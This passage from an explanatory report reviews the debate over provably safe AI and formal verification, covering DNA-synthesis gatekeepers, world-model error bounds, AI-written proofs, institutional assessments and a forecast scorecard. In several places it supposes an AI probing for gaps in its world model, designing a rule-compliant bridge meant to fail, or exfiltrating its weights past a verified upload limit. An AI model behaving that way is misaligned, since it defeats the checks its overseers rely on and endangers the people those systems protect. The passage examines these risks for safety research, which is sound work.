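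The sharpest disagreement was about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that provably can't produce dangerous sequences. Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measuring the body's starting state would also be difficult, since mapping about a millionth of a human brain had taken Google a multi-year project and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

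Omohundro replied that he had in mind a simpler rule, under which the machine would make only sequences with a digital signature from a regulator or a database of safe sequences. Its hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. A rule against making unsigned sequences is easy to state exactly. Whoever approves the sequences would still have to judge the biology, and if they approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it.

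This is a good answer to the objection about simulating bodies, but it means giving up the claim that the DNA itself is provably harmless. It also leaves another of Dickson's objections unanswered, that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. Ammann lists a similar problem among the programme's open challenges, which is how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system they are using.

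Dalrymple and colleagues respond in three ways to the broader objection that the world may be too complex to model.

First, the guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this probability is only about 37% after a million steps, and reaching 99% would require an ε of about one in a hundred million. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and an error rate measured in ordinary use may not hold when an attacker, or the AI itself, looks for situations that the model gets wrong.

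Second, they argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world it acts in must be predictable enough to model. But the AI's predictive ability might be spread across billions of weights, in a form no expert can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might follow.

Their third response is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The reservoir's operators could then monitor how fast the water rises and open the gates as soon as it exceeds 10 cm an hour. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

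The history of bridge building gives some support to both proponents and sceptics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Imperfect models can therefore make a technology very reliable. But engineers who follow bridge design rules normally want the bridge to stand. An AI trying to build a weak bridge might find a design that follows every written rule and still collapses.

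The evidence about physical systems is also mixed. Verifiers have succeeded with some small controllers for drones and spacecraft, but human behaviour follows no known equations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a set of possible human actions without predicting which one will occur, though the larger the set, the fewer useful actions a system can prove safe.

### Whether AI will do the proving

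Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most software, bugs had cost less than the proofs needed to prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like those for seL4. He expected AI to make proofs much cheaper and increase demand for them, since people would not want to review all the code it produced.

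He expected that within a few years AI would need no expert guidance with proofs. He suspected that the main obstacle would then be persuading engineers that the methods had become practical. The AI-written proofs of 2026 strongly support his prediction about cost, but they are weaker evidence about adoption because AI developers and verification specialists led many of the largest projects.

Dalrymple and colleagues had also expected AI to take over much of this work. They proposed an AI that would learn only from mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would have little knowledge of the outside world and no means to affect it. Instead, general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5.5 learned to write proofs before anyone needed such a system. Proofs became easier to produce sooner, but without the safety benefits of isolation.

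Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast was right, and Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is one example.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help nearly as much with models of the physical world, at least before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Progress in theorem proving is consistent with that view. However, AI can already prove security properties of real software, which weakens his broader claim that major AI support for verifying defences against AI threats would also have to wait for superintelligence.

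Omohundro was wrong to claim that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safe system has a proof of its safety. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in a standard set of axioms and deletes a user's files if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never deletes anything, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove that it never will. Omohundro's practical advice avoids this problem because he recommends designing systems from the start so that their safety is provable.

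### Institutional judgements

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research priorities that came out of an April 2025 conference on AI safety, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. It describes formal and quantitative verification as a potentially strong foundation for safe systems, but concludes that, with the models and methods of the time, these techniques could not provide strong assurance about how frontier systems would behave.

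Three of the eight members of the planning committee, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had also co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their involvement makes the negative assessment more credible, because they had reason to favour the approach. It also means the hopes for future work expressed in the report do not independently support their earlier paper.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance but did not place it among the ten most cost-effective areas. The proposed projects mostly concern the systems around a model, including networks, audit logs and the boundaries between agents.

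One proposal is to prove that an agent can't upload more than a fixed amount of data. A trillion-parameter model stored with one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, so with a limit of 5 GB a day, stealing all the weights through the verified connection would take 200 days. The proof would not depend on the agent's intentions, but it wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a disk.

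The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, and one of the authors, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, the recommendation on formal verification could help the company's market. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the authors, had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

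### Scoring the forecasts

The table includes two of ARIA's goals because their progress shows how well the programme anticipated events.

| Forecast or goal | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves theorems at PhD level by 2026 | Experts cited by Omohundro, 2024 | Correct |
| Verified AI systems need a dedicated machine learning effort | ARIA, original plan | Abandoned in 2025 because general models improved so quickly |
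| Gatekeeper protects an AI system in a critical physical setting | ARIA, original plan | The programme ends in 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity |
| International agreement to use gatekeepers | Original plan, as described by Ammann | Less likely, in her judgement |
| AI gives little help with models of the physical world before superintelligence | Dickson, 2024 | Not settled |
| AI writes proofs without expert guidance within a few years | Kleppmann, 2025 | Not due, but progress has been fast |
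| Formal verification becomes mainstream | Kleppmann, 2025 | No deadline or agreed measure |

Only the first forecast has reached its deadline. It was about AI's mathematical ability, so its outcome is weak evidence of how well these experts can predict the size of network that verifiers will handle. None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for verifying a frontier model's weights. Another participant in the debate between Dickson and Omohundro offered a bet on whether known physics can explain all everyday experience, but its outcome would not have settled whether anyone can build a world model accurate enough for a safety proof.
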